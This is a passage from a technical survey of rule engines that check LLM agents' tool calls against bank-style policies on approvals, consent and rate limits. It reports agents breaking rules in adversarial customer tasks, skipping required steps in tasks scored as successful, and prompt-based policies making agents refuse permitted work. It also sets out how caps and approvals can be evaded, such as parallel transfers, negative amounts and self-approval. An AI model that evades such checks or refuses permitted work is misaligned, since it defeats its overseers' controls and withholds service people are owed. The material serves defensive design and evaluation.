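The grammar also cannot count events or compute sums over them. A rule can limit a session to one refund by prohibiting Seq(refund, refund). But each predicate relates at most two calls, so every predicate has the same value in a session with two identical refunds as in one with three, provided the tools' records don't differ. No combination of the predicates can therefore express "at most two refunds" from the history alone.

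### The experiment with simulated customers

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They added 17 retail and 17 airline adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as cancelling someone else's order. *Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules. *Task success* is the share in which it followed the rules and did what the customer needed. Each figure averages three trials.

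| Agent | Retail: conformance | Retail: task success | Airline: conformance | Airline: task success | Adversarial retail: conformance | Adversarial airline: conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% | 70.6% | 78.4% |
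| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% | 100% | 100% |

Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 13 of the 17 adversarial retail tasks, though it completed the customer's harmful goal in only five. With Agent-C, neither model completed a harmful goal. Task success rose by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points, and the smallest of these gains amounts to less than one airline task.

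The comparison with other safeguards used only the smaller open-weight Qwen3 models. The other safeguards were DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the policy in English, and AgentSpec, a rule language without access to the tools' records. On retail tasks with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, conformance was 37.7% with no safeguard, 77.1% with DynaGuard, 84.1% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C also had the highest task success on these tasks, at 53.3%. On airline tasks, AgentSpec had slightly higher task success than Agent-C, at 38.7% against 35.8%.

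Some of the failures are actions that a looser prerequisite would permit. In one adversarial task, the agent under AgentSpec authenticated the customer and then tried to open someone else's order, which a rule without the "same account" condition would allow. Under DynaGuard, an agent cancelled a stranger's reservation without authenticating anyone.

Agent-C's 100% conformance follows from its design, because conformance means obeying the rules as encoded and Agent-C allows only calls that obey them. The score confirms that the program works, but not that the rules were encoded correctly.

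Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the English policy. The generated rule for reading a user's details requires an earlier successful search by email but accepts any user ID, while the handwritten rule accepts only the ID that the search returned. Under the generated rule, a customer could identify herself as one person and then read another's details. Kamath and colleagues call both rules correct, and an agent using the generated set also scored 100%.

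Some models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, still struggle to make calls in the required order. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on artificial procedures of up to 50 calls. Of the six groups of requirements, all seven models did worst on the overall order of calls. Blocking a wrong call once, with a warning, improved compliance for five models and slightly reduced it for two of the stronger ones.

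### Telling the agent which step is missing

When an engine refuses a call because a prerequisite hasn't been met, it can also return the step the agent needs to take first. Anand and colleagues found that agents often got stuck without such advice. In one travel task, AgentSpec correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy class, and in five runs the agent booked no flight. In an airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups.

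MENTOR returns the policy sentence that was violated and a complete call the agent may make next, such as a distance check with the two cities filled in. On retail tasks adapted from a later version of τ-bench, the share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded rose from 21% to 40% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These scores come from the benchmark's own evaluator rather than MENTOR's encoded rules, so they can reveal mistakes in the encoding. The scores are low because one failure in five attempts fails the task.

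### Contracts compiled into automata

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that checks LTLf formulas without a solver. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent developed from the lab's open-source software.

Each rule is a *contract* with two formulas, an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid information from a policy service. The guarantee describes what the agent must do, such as keep refunds within the authorized limit. A session satisfies the contract if assumption → guarantee is true. Because the two formulas are separate, reports can show whether a fault was in the agent or the service.

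Their formula for "refund only after a policy check" has the same form as the VERIFICATION RULE without past-time operators:

(¬refund until check) ∨ always ¬refund

This formula is the "attempted" version because it requires only a call to the checking tool. Stricter versions need other *interaction predicates*, which test the current event and some stored facts. One tests a tool's result, and another compares an argument with a stored value, such as the verified account. A third gives the time since an event, but Xiao and colleagues treat it as a software addition outside their formal model. The LTLf formula therefore handles the order of events, while the code that maintains the stored facts handles account comparisons and elapsed time.

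In theory, each formula becomes a finite automaton that reads one event at a time. In practice, ContrAgent stores what remains of the formula and simplifies it after each event, so checks do not slow down as the session gets longer. In one benchmark, the median check took about 0.1 milliseconds. Agent-C raised the average time for an ordinary task with the largest Qwen3 model from 333 to 480 seconds, although that includes generating new calls after refusals.

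ContrAgent's faster method can miss conflicts that Agent-C would catch, because it checks each contract separately during a session. Suppose one contract requires the agent to close `/root` after opening it, and another forbids closing it. ContrAgent would let the agent open `/root`, because the duty to close it is still pending and the agent has not yet broken the ban.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark of written procedures in seven customer-service domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

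| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The agent in the 32% row never saw the procedure, so that result does not show that the model ignored its instructions. The more useful comparison is with putting the procedure in the prompt, which made the agent refuse many permitted tasks. When procedures had ten or more constraints, the agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, the contracts came directly from the benchmark's structured procedures, so the test provides little evidence of how well anyone can translate an ordinary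 policy document into contracts.

ContrAgent did less well on recordings of other agents, detecting about 75% of 5,435 unsafe SOPBench sessions from 23 models. Correcting any misread results of the main action would have raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to rules missing from the contract library.

Two other kinds of risk were tested on recordings. Contracts that track where data came from would have reduced successful prompt injections from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models, and would have blocked 0.8% of legitimate work. On R-Judge, a set of 571 safe and unsafe agent records, ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were correct.

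Xiao and colleagues looked for broken rules in sessions that the later version of τ-bench counted as successful. They used 37 rules that a program can check from the names, arguments and order of tool calls. They left out rules that need facts from the database, which Agent-C could have read. OpenAI's o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful telecom sessions. The benchmark does not detect this because it checks only the final state of the database, which can be correct even if the agent skipped a required step.

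## Rules that require consent before an action

A consent rule is a prerequisite rule in which the earlier event is somebody's agreement. People agree to particular things, often for one occasion, and they can change their minds. Anyone writing a consent rule therefore has to answer five questions, and expressing the answers requires different features of the policy language.

| Question | Example | What the language needs |
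|---|---|---|
| Who agreed? | a supervisor, not the customer | a condition on a field that names the approver |
| To what? | a refund of charge C17 | correlation between the approval and the request |
| For how long? | 30 minutes | a time window |
| For how many uses? | one refund | "since", an identifier or a comparison of counts |
| Can they withdraw it? | yes, until the refund goes through | "since", with withdrawal as another event that ends the consent |

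The bank's APPROVAL RULE covers four of these points. A supervisor must approve the particular charge, and the approval is valid for one refund and does not expire. The rule does not specify whether approval can be withdrawn.

The question of who agreed is harder than it looks. A Dogwood event records the principal who made the request, which for `request_approval` is the user on whose behalf the agent is working, not the supervisor who answers. The supervisor's name could come only from the tool's output, and the bank's tool returns just yes or no. That is enough if the tool asks only supervisors, but not for a rule that two *different* supervisors must approve. AWS warns that counting approvals cannot enforce such a rule, because two approvals from one person also make two. If the tool returned the name s of the supervisor, MFOTL could express it:

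∃s, s′ (s ≠ s′ ∧ once approved(c, s) ∧ once approved(c, s′))

Dogwood's operator for counting different values, which InfoQ describes, could do the same.

The agent must also not be the approver. In its private-banking example, AWS recognises an approval by a call to the tool `approve_trade` with `input.status: "approved"`. The model writes this argument, so an agent with access to the tool could approve its own trades unless the tool checked who was calling. The bank's rule is safer because it tests the tool's output.

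### The APPROVAL RULE with "since"

Let refund(a, c, m) be a request to refund m dollars of charge c to account a. Let approved(c) be a supervisor's positive answer about c, and refunded(c) a successful refund of c. The rule is

always ∀a, c, m. (refund(a, c, m) ∧ m > 500 → (¬refunded(c) since approved(c)))

The part after the arrow is true if a supervisor approved the charge and no refund of it has succeeded since. In the bank's sample trace, the refund that failed at 10:08:09 leaves the approval usable, because an error event does not make refunded(C17) true. The refund that succeeded at 10:09:03 uses up the approval, so the request at 10:20:30 breaks the rule.

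AWS publishes a one-use approval policy of the same form. With shorter tool names, it reads:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when temporal {
    !Action::"transfer_funds"::response{ eventResource: resource }
    since within 1h
    Action::"get_account_balance"::response{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

The example has no approval tool, so it uses a balance lookup as the approval. The policy adds a one-hour limit, which the bank's rule lacks, but it doesn't correlate the approval with a particular transfer, so one approval permits the next transfer, whatever its amount or destination. The private-banking policy has the same gap, so an adviser's approval of a $30,000 trade would also permit a $3 million trade in a different security. The bank would need the line `input.charge: context.input.charge` in both event conditions, and tests that the approval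 and the refund returned positive results.

AWS says the first condition must match on `::response`, because the record already includes the request that the engine is deciding. If the condition were "no transfer *request* since the approval", the current request would make it false, and the engine would refuse every transfer.

Both policies can also use up an approval on a transaction that did not need one. Suppose a supervisor approves charge C17, and the agent first refunds $300 of it. The formula counts that as the one refund the approval allows, so a later refund of $700 violates it. If the bank wants small refunds to leave the approval intact, `refunded` has to include the amount, and the formula has to count only refunds over $500. In the private-banking example, a $15,000 trade is below the approval threshold but still uses up the approval for a large trade.

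Because only a successful action uses up the approval, a second request can pass while the first is still running. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe a policy language that avoids this by using up the approval before the tool runs, even if the tool then fails. Their reason is that the outcome of a failed call may be unknown. For example, a payment system that stops responding may have made the payment anyway. The drawback is that the bank's agent would have needed a new approval from the supervisor after the failure at 10:08:09.

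### When the amount changes after approval

Suppose the agent asks a supervisor to approve charge C17, and the supervisor approves it expecting a refund of $800. The agent then requests a refund of $1,800. The APPROVAL RULE permits this because it matches only the charge. No policy language can fix the rule with the present tools, because `request_approval` does not take an amount, so the record does not show how much the supervisor expected to refund.

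If the bank adds an amount to the approval tool, the rule can require the two amounts to be equal. In an AWS example about selling shares, the approval must match both the stock and the number of shares. A bank might prefer to treat the approved amount as a maximum, so that the agent can refund less without asking again:

refund(a, c, m) ∧ m > 500 → ∃m′ (m ≤ m′ ∧ (¬refunded(c) since approved(c, m′)))

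Here m′ is the approved amount. LTLf cannot express either version for arbitrary amounts, because both compare data from different events.

Agenra is stricter because each approval applies to one exact call, including the stored values that the call uses. In the paper's main example, the agent sends a summary of a private report to Alice. If the agent edits the summary after approval, the engine rejects the call. It also rejects a call that uses a newly computed summary with identical text, because the approval is tied to the stored value and not to its content.

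*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that avoids the comparison by saving a call that needs approval, with all its parameters, and running the saved call once the approver agrees. The agent does not send the request again, so it has no opportunity to change the amount.

In systems that compare a call's arguments with the approved ones, the agent needs to find out why an approval no longer works. *Sapien* returns the argument that failed and the code of the condition it failed. An agent that sees that the amount doesn't match can ask for a new approval instead of repeating the call.

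### Two approvals and then two refunds

A customer disputes charge C20, which covers two hotel nights at $600 each. The supervisor approves a refund for each night, and the agent then makes the refunds.

| Time | Event | ¬refunded(C20) since approved(C20) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | approval of C20 | | |
| 11:02 | approval of C20 | | |
| 11:05 | request: refund $600 of C20 | true | permit |
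| 11:06 | response: refund succeeded | | |
| 11:10 | request: refund $600 of C20 | false | refuse |

At 11:10 the formula is false because a refund has succeeded since both approvals, even though there were two approvals and only one refund. The engine would have permitted both refunds if the agent had made the first before getting the second approval. Under the "since" rule, each approval authorizes only the next refund, so approvals do not accumulate. AWS's one-use policy behaves the same way. Matching the amounts does not help, because both amounts are $600.

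The mistake is on the safe side because, if each refund finishes before the agent requests the next, no two refunds above $500 can share an approval. The agent can also always ask the supervisor again. If the bank wants to avoid a third request to the supervisor, it can repair the rule in two ways.

One repair gives each approval a number. `request_approval` returns a number p, and `refund` takes it as an extra argument:

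refund(a, c, m, p) ∧ m > 500 → once approved(p, c) ∧ ¬once refunded(p)

The model writes the approval number p, but an invented number fails because the approval tool must have returned p for this charge. A number that the agent has already used successfully also fails. Expressing this rule requires correlation but no counting, provided the tool never issues the same number twice.

The other repair leaves the tools unchanged and compares two counts. Let A be the number of approvals of the charge so far, and R the number of successful refunds. The engine permits a refund if R < A. R is 0 at 11:05 and 1 at 11:10, and A is 2 at both times, so the engine permits both refunds. It would deny a third request because R would then be 2.

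MFOTL with aggregation can express this comparison, but the formula must treat the first refund separately, because a grouped count with no matching events has no value. Another difficulty arises when approvals expire. Suppose they last an hour, and the engine counts only the events of the past hour. Supervisors approve refunds at 10:00 and 10:55, and the agent makes the first refund at 10:58. When it requests the second at 11:05, the 10:00 approval has left the window but the 10:58 refund has not. Both counts are 1, so the engine refuses the request, even though the 10:55 approval is still valid and the 10:00 approval could have covered the first refund. Numbering the approvals avoids this problem, because the agent can present the 10:00 approval for the first refund and the 10:55 approval for the second.

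LTLf cannot compare the number of refunds with the number of approvals, even for a single charge. Consider the traces that consist of some approvals followed by some refunds, with no more refunds than approvals. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, so it is enough to show that no finite automaton accepts exactly these traces. Suppose an automaton with k states did.

1. Run it on 0, 1, 2, …, k approvals. That makes k + 1 sequences but only k states, so two of the sequences must end in the same state. Call their lengths i and j, with i < j.
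2. Add j refunds to each. The automaton starts from the same state and reads the same events, so it gives the same verdict both times.
3. The correct verdicts differ, because j refunds are acceptable after j approvals but not after i.

The assumption is therefore false. The argument applies to every language that finite automata can match, including LDLf, which extends LTLf with regular expressions. It depends on the number of approvals being unlimited. If the bank never allowed more than ten unused approvals at a time, an automaton could have a state for each number from zero to ten, and a long LTLf formula could express the rule.

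Numbered approvals also help when approvals overlap. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete A and B once each. The engine searches a list of permissions in order and uses up the first that fits. The first permission covers B and the second covers A, so the agent can delete A and then B. If the first permission is widened to cover either object, deleting A uses it up and leaves nothing for B, so adding authority has blocked an intended deletion. It has also allowed a forbidden one, because the agent can now delete A twice. If the agent had to name the permission it was using, it could still delete both objects. Widening the permission would still be a mistake, though, because the agent could also still delete A twice.

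### When the supervisor withdraws the approval

Suppose the supervisor approves a refund at 11:00 and learns at 11:03 that the hotel has already repaid the customer. If the record contains an event withdrawn(c), the rule needs one more condition:

refund(a, c, m) ∧ m > 500 → ((¬refunded(c) ∧ ¬withdrawn(c)) since approved(c))

A new approval after the withdrawal makes the formula true again. An AWS policy of this form permits a transfer only if a confirmation took place in the last five minutes and nothing has invalidated it since.

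If two approvals are outstanding, a withdrawal cancels both under this formula. Numbering the approvals lets the supervisor cancel only one. Lowering an approved amount from $1,000 to $800 also requires a withdrawal. Under the rule that treats the approved amount as a maximum, the $1,000 approval remains valid until a refund or withdrawal ends it, regardless of what the supervisor approves later.

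The formula is easy to write, but recording the withdrawal in the agent's session may be hard. In Amazon's service, each session is tied to one session identifier and one user identity. If the supervisor withdrew the approval through a separate tool under their own identity, the event would go into a different session, and the agent's refund would still pass. The original approval avoids this problem because it arrives as the answer to the agent's own call. The bank could make the agent call an `approval_status` tool and permit the refund only within, say, ten seconds of a positive answer. A withdrawal during those ten seconds could still go unnoticed.

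### Approvals that travel with the request

A stateless engine can check much of this if the approval arrives with the request. The approval system writes a short record with the approver, the charge, the maximum amount and the expiry time, and adds a digital signature. The agent can carry the record but cannot change it without invalidating the signature. The host program verifies the signature and puts the contents in the context, where Cedar can read them:

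```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless {
    context has approval && context has now
    && context.approval.charge == context.input.charge
    && context.input.amount <= context.approval.max_amount
    && context.now < context.approval.expires
};
```

The rule relies on the schema to require the other fields, because a missing field would cause an error and Cedar would ignore the rule. Cedar can then check the scope and expiry, and it could check the approver in the same way. Signed approvals also work across sessions, which suits a supervisor who signs in separately.

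Cedar cannot check that the agent uses the approval only once. If the approval expires at 10:30, the requests at 10:09:00 and 10:20:30 in the sample trace can both carry it, and both pass. A policy would have to mark the approval as used after the first refund, but Cedar policies have no side effects (AWS, *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). A short expiry leaves less time for reuse. To prevent reuse, the payment system can keep a list of used approval numbers and reject a second refund with the same number. Withdrawing an approval also requires a list outside the policy, because the signature remains valid after the supervisor changes their mind.

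### Asking at the moment of the call

The host can also ask for consent when the agent proposes the call. The person sees the exact call and the answer applies only to that call, so the engine does not need to match an old approval to a new request or track whether the agent has used the approval. It does need a third verdict besides permit and deny, which means "ask now". *Agentao* (2026) describes a program for running agents, with a decision function that returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), the agent writes code, and the system scans it for sensitive tools before running it. If the system finds one, it pauses until somebody approves.

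Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", but a host program can derive a third verdict, "ask the user", by querying Cedar twice, first with the context field `user_approved` set to false and then with it set to true. If Cedar allows the call both times, no consent is needed. If it denies the call both times, the call is forbidden even with consent. If it allows the call only when the field is true, the host asks the user for consent.

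AgentSpec makes asking part of the policy language. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, give this example:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The *trigger* is an event that makes the engine evaluate the rule, such as a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of a task. The *check* lists predicates, which are ordinary functions that return true or false. If all of them return true, the engine carries out the *enforcement*, which can be asking the user, stopping, running a predefined action, or prompting the language model to re-evaluate its plan. In the example, the agent must ask before it transfers money to anyone outside the family.

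AgentSpec has no temporal operators. A developer could program the two-approvals rule in a predicate function, which can read the agent's earlier actions, but someone reading the rule would see only the function's name. Rules that depend only on the current call don't need temporal operators or access to earlier actions.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for, so there was nothing to flag. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the remaining 364 programs. Wang and colleagues then reviewed the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 harmless ones run, which a rule that denied every flagged program would have blocked.

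On household-robot tasks, the agent with AgentSpec completed no hazardous instructions in any of the ten categories. Without it, the agent completed up to 79% of them, depending on the category. The share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with AgentSpec. Evaluating the predicates took less than three milliseconds on average, excluding the time a person takes to answer. These results are from 2025 agents and mainly show that the rules work when a person writes them for known risks. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules, they caught 87% of the risky code cases. Some rules failed because o1 listed only the sensitive files it had seen in examples.

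At the bank, AgentSpec's `user_inspection` would send the approval request to the agent's user, who is the customer and would approve the refund. The host would have to send the request to a supervisor instead. A refusal in AgentSpec also ends the agent's task, but the bank would want the agent to explain the refusal and continue with the dispute.

Supervisors may take a while to answer. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent can do other work in the meantime, and the system notifies it when the answer arrives. But other rules may give a different result by then. If a transfer waits forty minutes for approval, the customer's identity check will have expired. The engine should therefore recheck the call against all the rules before running it.

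### A typed "yes"

Customers often give consent in conversation. For example, the agent writes, "I can refund $800 to your card. Shall I go ahead?" and the customer types "yes". The bank's trace has no event for this answer because no tool ran, so neither Cedar nor MFOTL can test for it until something records the consent as an event.

The agent could record the customer's consent by calling a `record_consent` tool, but then the rule would depend on the model's account of what the customer wrote. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls and takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims.

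A program can check for consent by searching the user's messages for words of agreement. By default, the detector in *POLAR* (2026) looks in the last three user messages for words such as "yes", "ok", "sure" and "please". A negation before the word, such as "not" or "don't", cancels the match, so "I'm not sure" does not count as consent. But "please tell me the fee first" would count, and so would "yes, that's my address", although it answers a different question.

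A language model can interpret such answers in context, but this requires another model call, which can itself be wrong. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model reads the conversation and the policy before it allows or blocks a tool call. One variant receives only the tool calls and their results, so it cannot see a typed "yes". When Yu and colleagues reimplemented PolicyGuard, it made simulated conversations take 74% longer on average. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a model decides whether the facts from tools and the user's consent meet the policy, and separate software blocks any tool that changes data until the model authorizes it.

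A reliable record of the customer's words doesn't settle what they agreed to. Yu and colleagues tested an agent on airline tasks whose policy requires the user's confirmation. Under a strict reading of the confirmation clause, the agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its calls that change data when it had no safeguards, and in 2.6% with their system in place. Under a more permissive "batch" reading, in which one "yes" presumably covers several changes, the agent without safeguards broke the policy in 36.8% of these calls. But strict rules about reusing a confirmation also block legitimate work. In a replay of successful conversations, one rule would have refused five of the agent's six calls to one tool, mainly because earlier actions had used up the confirmation.

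The bank can avoid most of this guesswork with a button that displays the charge and the amount. When the customer presses it, the host records an event confirmed(c, m). The formula for a supervisor's approval then works for the customer's consent, with confirmed(c, m) in place of approved(c, m).

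## Rate limits and cumulative caps

An approval covers one refund, so the APPROVAL RULE would not stop an agent from making forty refunds with forty approvals. The VERIFICATION RULE would not stop it from moving $50,000 in transfers of $200 if the identity checks were recent. The LIMIT RULES cover such cases by allowing at most three refund attempts per account in an hour, and transfers totalling at most $5,000 in an hour. To apply them, an engine must count or add up earlier events, and small differences in what it counts can change the decision.

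### Four ways to read "three refunds an hour"

Suppose the bank had written only "at most three refunds an hour". The agent has made these refund requests for account 4410, and the engine must now decide whether to allow the last one.

| Time | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:40 | C31 | succeeded |
| 10:45 | C32 | failed |
| 10:55 | C32 | succeeded |
| 11:05 | C33 | |

The engine refuses the request if the count is above three. The top row of the next table gives the bank's actual rule, and each other row changes one part of it.

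| What the engine counts | Count at 11:05 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| attempts on the account in the last 60 minutes, including the current one | 4 | refuse |
| the same, but since 11:00 | 1 | permit |
| the same, but only for charge C33 | 1 | permit |
| the same, but without the failed attempt | 3 | permit |
| the same, but without the current attempt | 3 | permit |

A limit of three refunds per clock hour allows bursts, since an agent can make three at 10:59 and three more at 11:00. PromptGate's *Rate Limits*, the documentation of a small gateway product, gives the example of a one-call-a-minute limit under which calls at 13:59:55 and 14:00:05 both succeed. PromptGate uses clock-aligned windows because sliding ones use more resources. A clock-hour limit needs one counter per account, while a sliding limit of three needs the times of the last three attempts, and a sliding cap on money needs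 the time and amount of every transfer in the window. Dogwood has only sliding windows so far, though InfoQ reports that clock-based ones are on its roadmap.

The *key*, the field by which the engine groups events, can matter more than the window. Privy's *Stateful policies*, the documentation for a cryptocurrency wallet service, has an example that caps transfers at 1,000 USDC (a digital dollar) per recipient in 24 hours. Each recipient has a separate total, so an agent could send 1,000 to each of fifty recipients and stay within the limit. A bank worried about an emptied account would need to count by source account. Some products offer several keys at once. For example, NetBird's *Token & Budget Limits* describes caps on AI usage that administrators can set both per user and per group.

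Whether a limit should count attempts or successes depends on its purpose. A limit on attempts stops an agent that repeats a failing call in a loop, while a limit on successes caps the refunds customers receive. AWS advises policy writers that limits and caps usually concern attempts and that prerequisites usually concern outcomes.

A limit can easily be off by one if it is unclear whether the current call counts. Microsoft's *Multi-Agent Collective Policies*, a tutorial for software that governs groups of agents, sets a threshold of 3 and describes it as a maximum of three transfers a minute, but its example refuses the third. The example's results are also inconsistent, because the evaluator permits the second transfer and refuses the third with the same two transfers on record. A bank should test any limit with exactly the permitted number of calls and then one more.

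### Listing, counting and adding

LTLf can limit the number of refunds in a session by forbidding a list of one refund too many. With a time window added, an engine can check the following formula at the request it is deciding, where r labels a refund attempt:

¬once[0, 3600] (r ∧ next eventually (r ∧ next eventually (r ∧ next eventually r)))

The formula is false if some attempt in the last hour has three more after it. The record ends with the current request, so "eventually" covers nothing later. If the inner operators looked backwards, each with its own one-hour window, the hour would restart at every attempt. The engine would then refuse the last of four attempts made 50 minutes apart, even though they span two and a half hours.

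A limit of n needs n + 1 copies of r, so a limit of 200 needs 201. The bank would also need a separate formula for each account. This method does not work for the transfer limit because the labels do not contain amounts. The bank could create a label for every possible amount, but the formula would then have to cover every combination of amounts that exceeds $5,000.

MFOTL with aggregation expresses both limits directly. The refund limit becomes:

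refund(a, c, m) ∧ [COUNT k. once[0, 3600] (refund(a, c′, m′) ∧ tp(k))](n; a) → n ≤ 3

Here n is the number of refund requests for account a in the last hour. Raising the limit to 200 changes one number in the formula. The formula starts with the refund request, so it restricts only refunds. The SUM formula for the transfer limit must also start with a transfer request. Otherwise, an account over that limit could not receive a refund.

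In Cedar, the host program has to supply the count and the total. Suppose it puts both in the context, without the current call:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { context has earlier_attempts && context.earlier_attempts < 3 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
unless { context has earlier_total && context.input has amount
         && context.input.amount <= 5000 - context.earlier_total };
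```

The second rule subtracts the earlier total from the limit instead of adding the requested amount to the earlier total. Cedar raises an error when a sum exceeds its largest integer, and it ignores a forbid rule that raises an error. If the rule added the amounts, a request with a large enough amount could therefore get past it.

Rego can do the counting itself if the host supplies the earlier events:

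```
earlier := [e |
    some e in input.history
    e.tool == "refund"
    e.kind == "request"
    e.args.account == input.args.account
    input.time - e.time <= 3600
]

allow if {
    input.tool == "refund"
    count(earlier) < 3
}
```

Open Policy Agent's *Policy Reference* lists `count` among Rego's built-in aggregate functions. For the transfer limit, the policy would collect the amounts in a list, apply `sum` and add the current amount. Rego can also express the clock-hour version, which Dogwood cannot. If times are in seconds since 1970, it is enough to replace the last condition in the list with `floor(e.time / 3600) == floor(input.time / 3600)`.

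### Dogwood's count and sum policies

The bank's refund limit in Dogwood follows a pattern that AWS publishes for rate limits:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when temporal {
    exists (attempts: Long).
        (count for (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 1h (
                Action::"refund"::request{
                    eventResource: resource,
                    input.account: context.input.account
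                } && tp(t)))) == attempts
        && attempts > 3
};
```

The pattern in curly brackets matches refund requests for the same account as the current call. The expression `tp(t)` sets t to the matching event's position in the record, called a *time point* in Dogwood. The operator `formerly within 1h` limits the matches to the last hour, and `count` gives the number of different values of t. If that number, `attempts`, is above 3, the engine refuses the call. The current request is already in the record, so the fourth attempt in an hour gives a count of 4.

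The transfer limit has the same structure, but the part inside `when temporal` becomes:

```
exists (total: Long).
    (sum amt for (amt: Long), (t: Timepoint).
        where (formerly within 1h (
            Action::"transfer"::request{
                eventResource: resource,
                input.account: context.input.account,
                input.amount: amt
            } && tp(t)))) == total
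    && total > 5000
```

The line `input.amount: amt` stores the amount of each matching request in a variable. The engine then collects (amount, time point) pairs and adds up the amounts. As in MFOTL, the time point keeps the logic from dropping equal amounts as duplicates, so three transfers of $2,000 add up to $6,000, not $2,000.

Dropping duplicates is useful for other rules, such as a limit on how many *different* accounts receive money. A policy for that limit would count the values of `input.destination` without the time point, so two transfers to the same destination count once. For common cases, Dogwood's ready-made operators are shorter than these full versions.

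The choice between `>` and `>=` can change what a cap allows. An AWS example refuses a transfer when the total reaches 3,000, so only the first two of three 1,000 transfers pass. The bank's rule allows a total of exactly $5,000, so its refusal condition needs `>`, not `>=`.

A worse mistake is to add up the wrong events. In AWS's private-banking walkthrough, the policy that should cap a session's trades at $60,000 adds up a `cost` argument of `get_market_price` requests, which look up prices. The agent's trades would not change the total. Checking that the field exists in the schema would not reveal that the policy names the wrong tool.

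Negative amounts are another risk because Dogwood's `Long` is a signed integer. If the agent requests a transfer of −$4,000 and the engine permits it, the tool will presumably reject it, but the request event stays in the record and lowers the total by $4,000. The agent could then transfer $9,000 within the hour. The bank can prevent this by summing only positive amounts.

### Three transfers at once

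Agents can defeat a cumulative cap by issuing several tool calls without waiting for the results. AWS gave an example when it released Dogwood. As InfoQ recounts, three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a cap of $5,000. The policy has two versions, one that adds up response events and one that adds up request events. Suppose that no earlier transfers count toward the cap and that each transfer takes two seconds to complete.

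| Transfer request | Total over responses | Decision | Total over requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first $2,000 | $0 | permit | $2,000 | permit |
| second $2,000 | $0 | permit | $4,000 | permit |
| third $2,000 | $0 | permit | $6,000 | refuse |

A policy that adds up responses permits all three transfers, so $6,000 leaves the account. None of the transfers has finished when the engine decides, so none has a response event. A policy that adds up requests permits only $4,000. Adding the current transfer's amount to the response total would not help, because the total for each transfer would be only $2,000. The error can also exceed $1,000. If the agent sent a hundred such transfers at once, all would pass, and $200,000 would leave the account.

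The version with requests works only if the engine records each request before it decides on the next. Amazon's gateway does this within a session because it handles each session's authorization requests one at a time. If it handled the three requests in parallel, it might check each one against a record containing only that request, and would then allow all three.

Privy has the same gap. It adds the current request to the stored total when it checks the request, but updates that total only after signing the transaction, so several simultaneous requests can all pass. Privy warns customers about this and describes its caps as a way to prevent disasters rather than enforce an exact limit. It recommends combining them with a lower limit per transaction and fewer simultaneous requests. If each transfer is at most $500 and at most three run at once, spending can exceed a $5,000 cap by at most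 $1,000, because the check on each transfer misses at most two others. The evaluator in Microsoft's pipeline also records an action only after the action runs, so parallel transfers could all pass there too.

Adding up requests can also make a cap too strict. If two $2,000 transfers fail because the payment system is down, no money has moved, but the agent can transfer only $1,000 more in that hour. A more exact rule would count an amount from the moment of the request and stop counting it if the transfer fails. Suppose each request has an identifier r, and failed(r) records an error event for it. The rule is then

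transfer(r, a, d, m) ∧ [SUM m′. once[0, 3600] transfer(r′, a, d′, m′) ∧ ¬once[0, 3600] failed(r′)](s; a) → s ≤ 5000

The total s includes transfers that have succeeded or are still running, but not those that have failed. It doesn't need a time point, because the identifiers already distinguish transfers of equal amounts. The bank should exclude timeouts from failed(r), since a payment system that did not respond may still have moved the money. Events in Amazon's service have a request identifier, but AWS does not list it among the fields a policy can use. A bank that uses the service may therefore have to accept the stricter total over requests.

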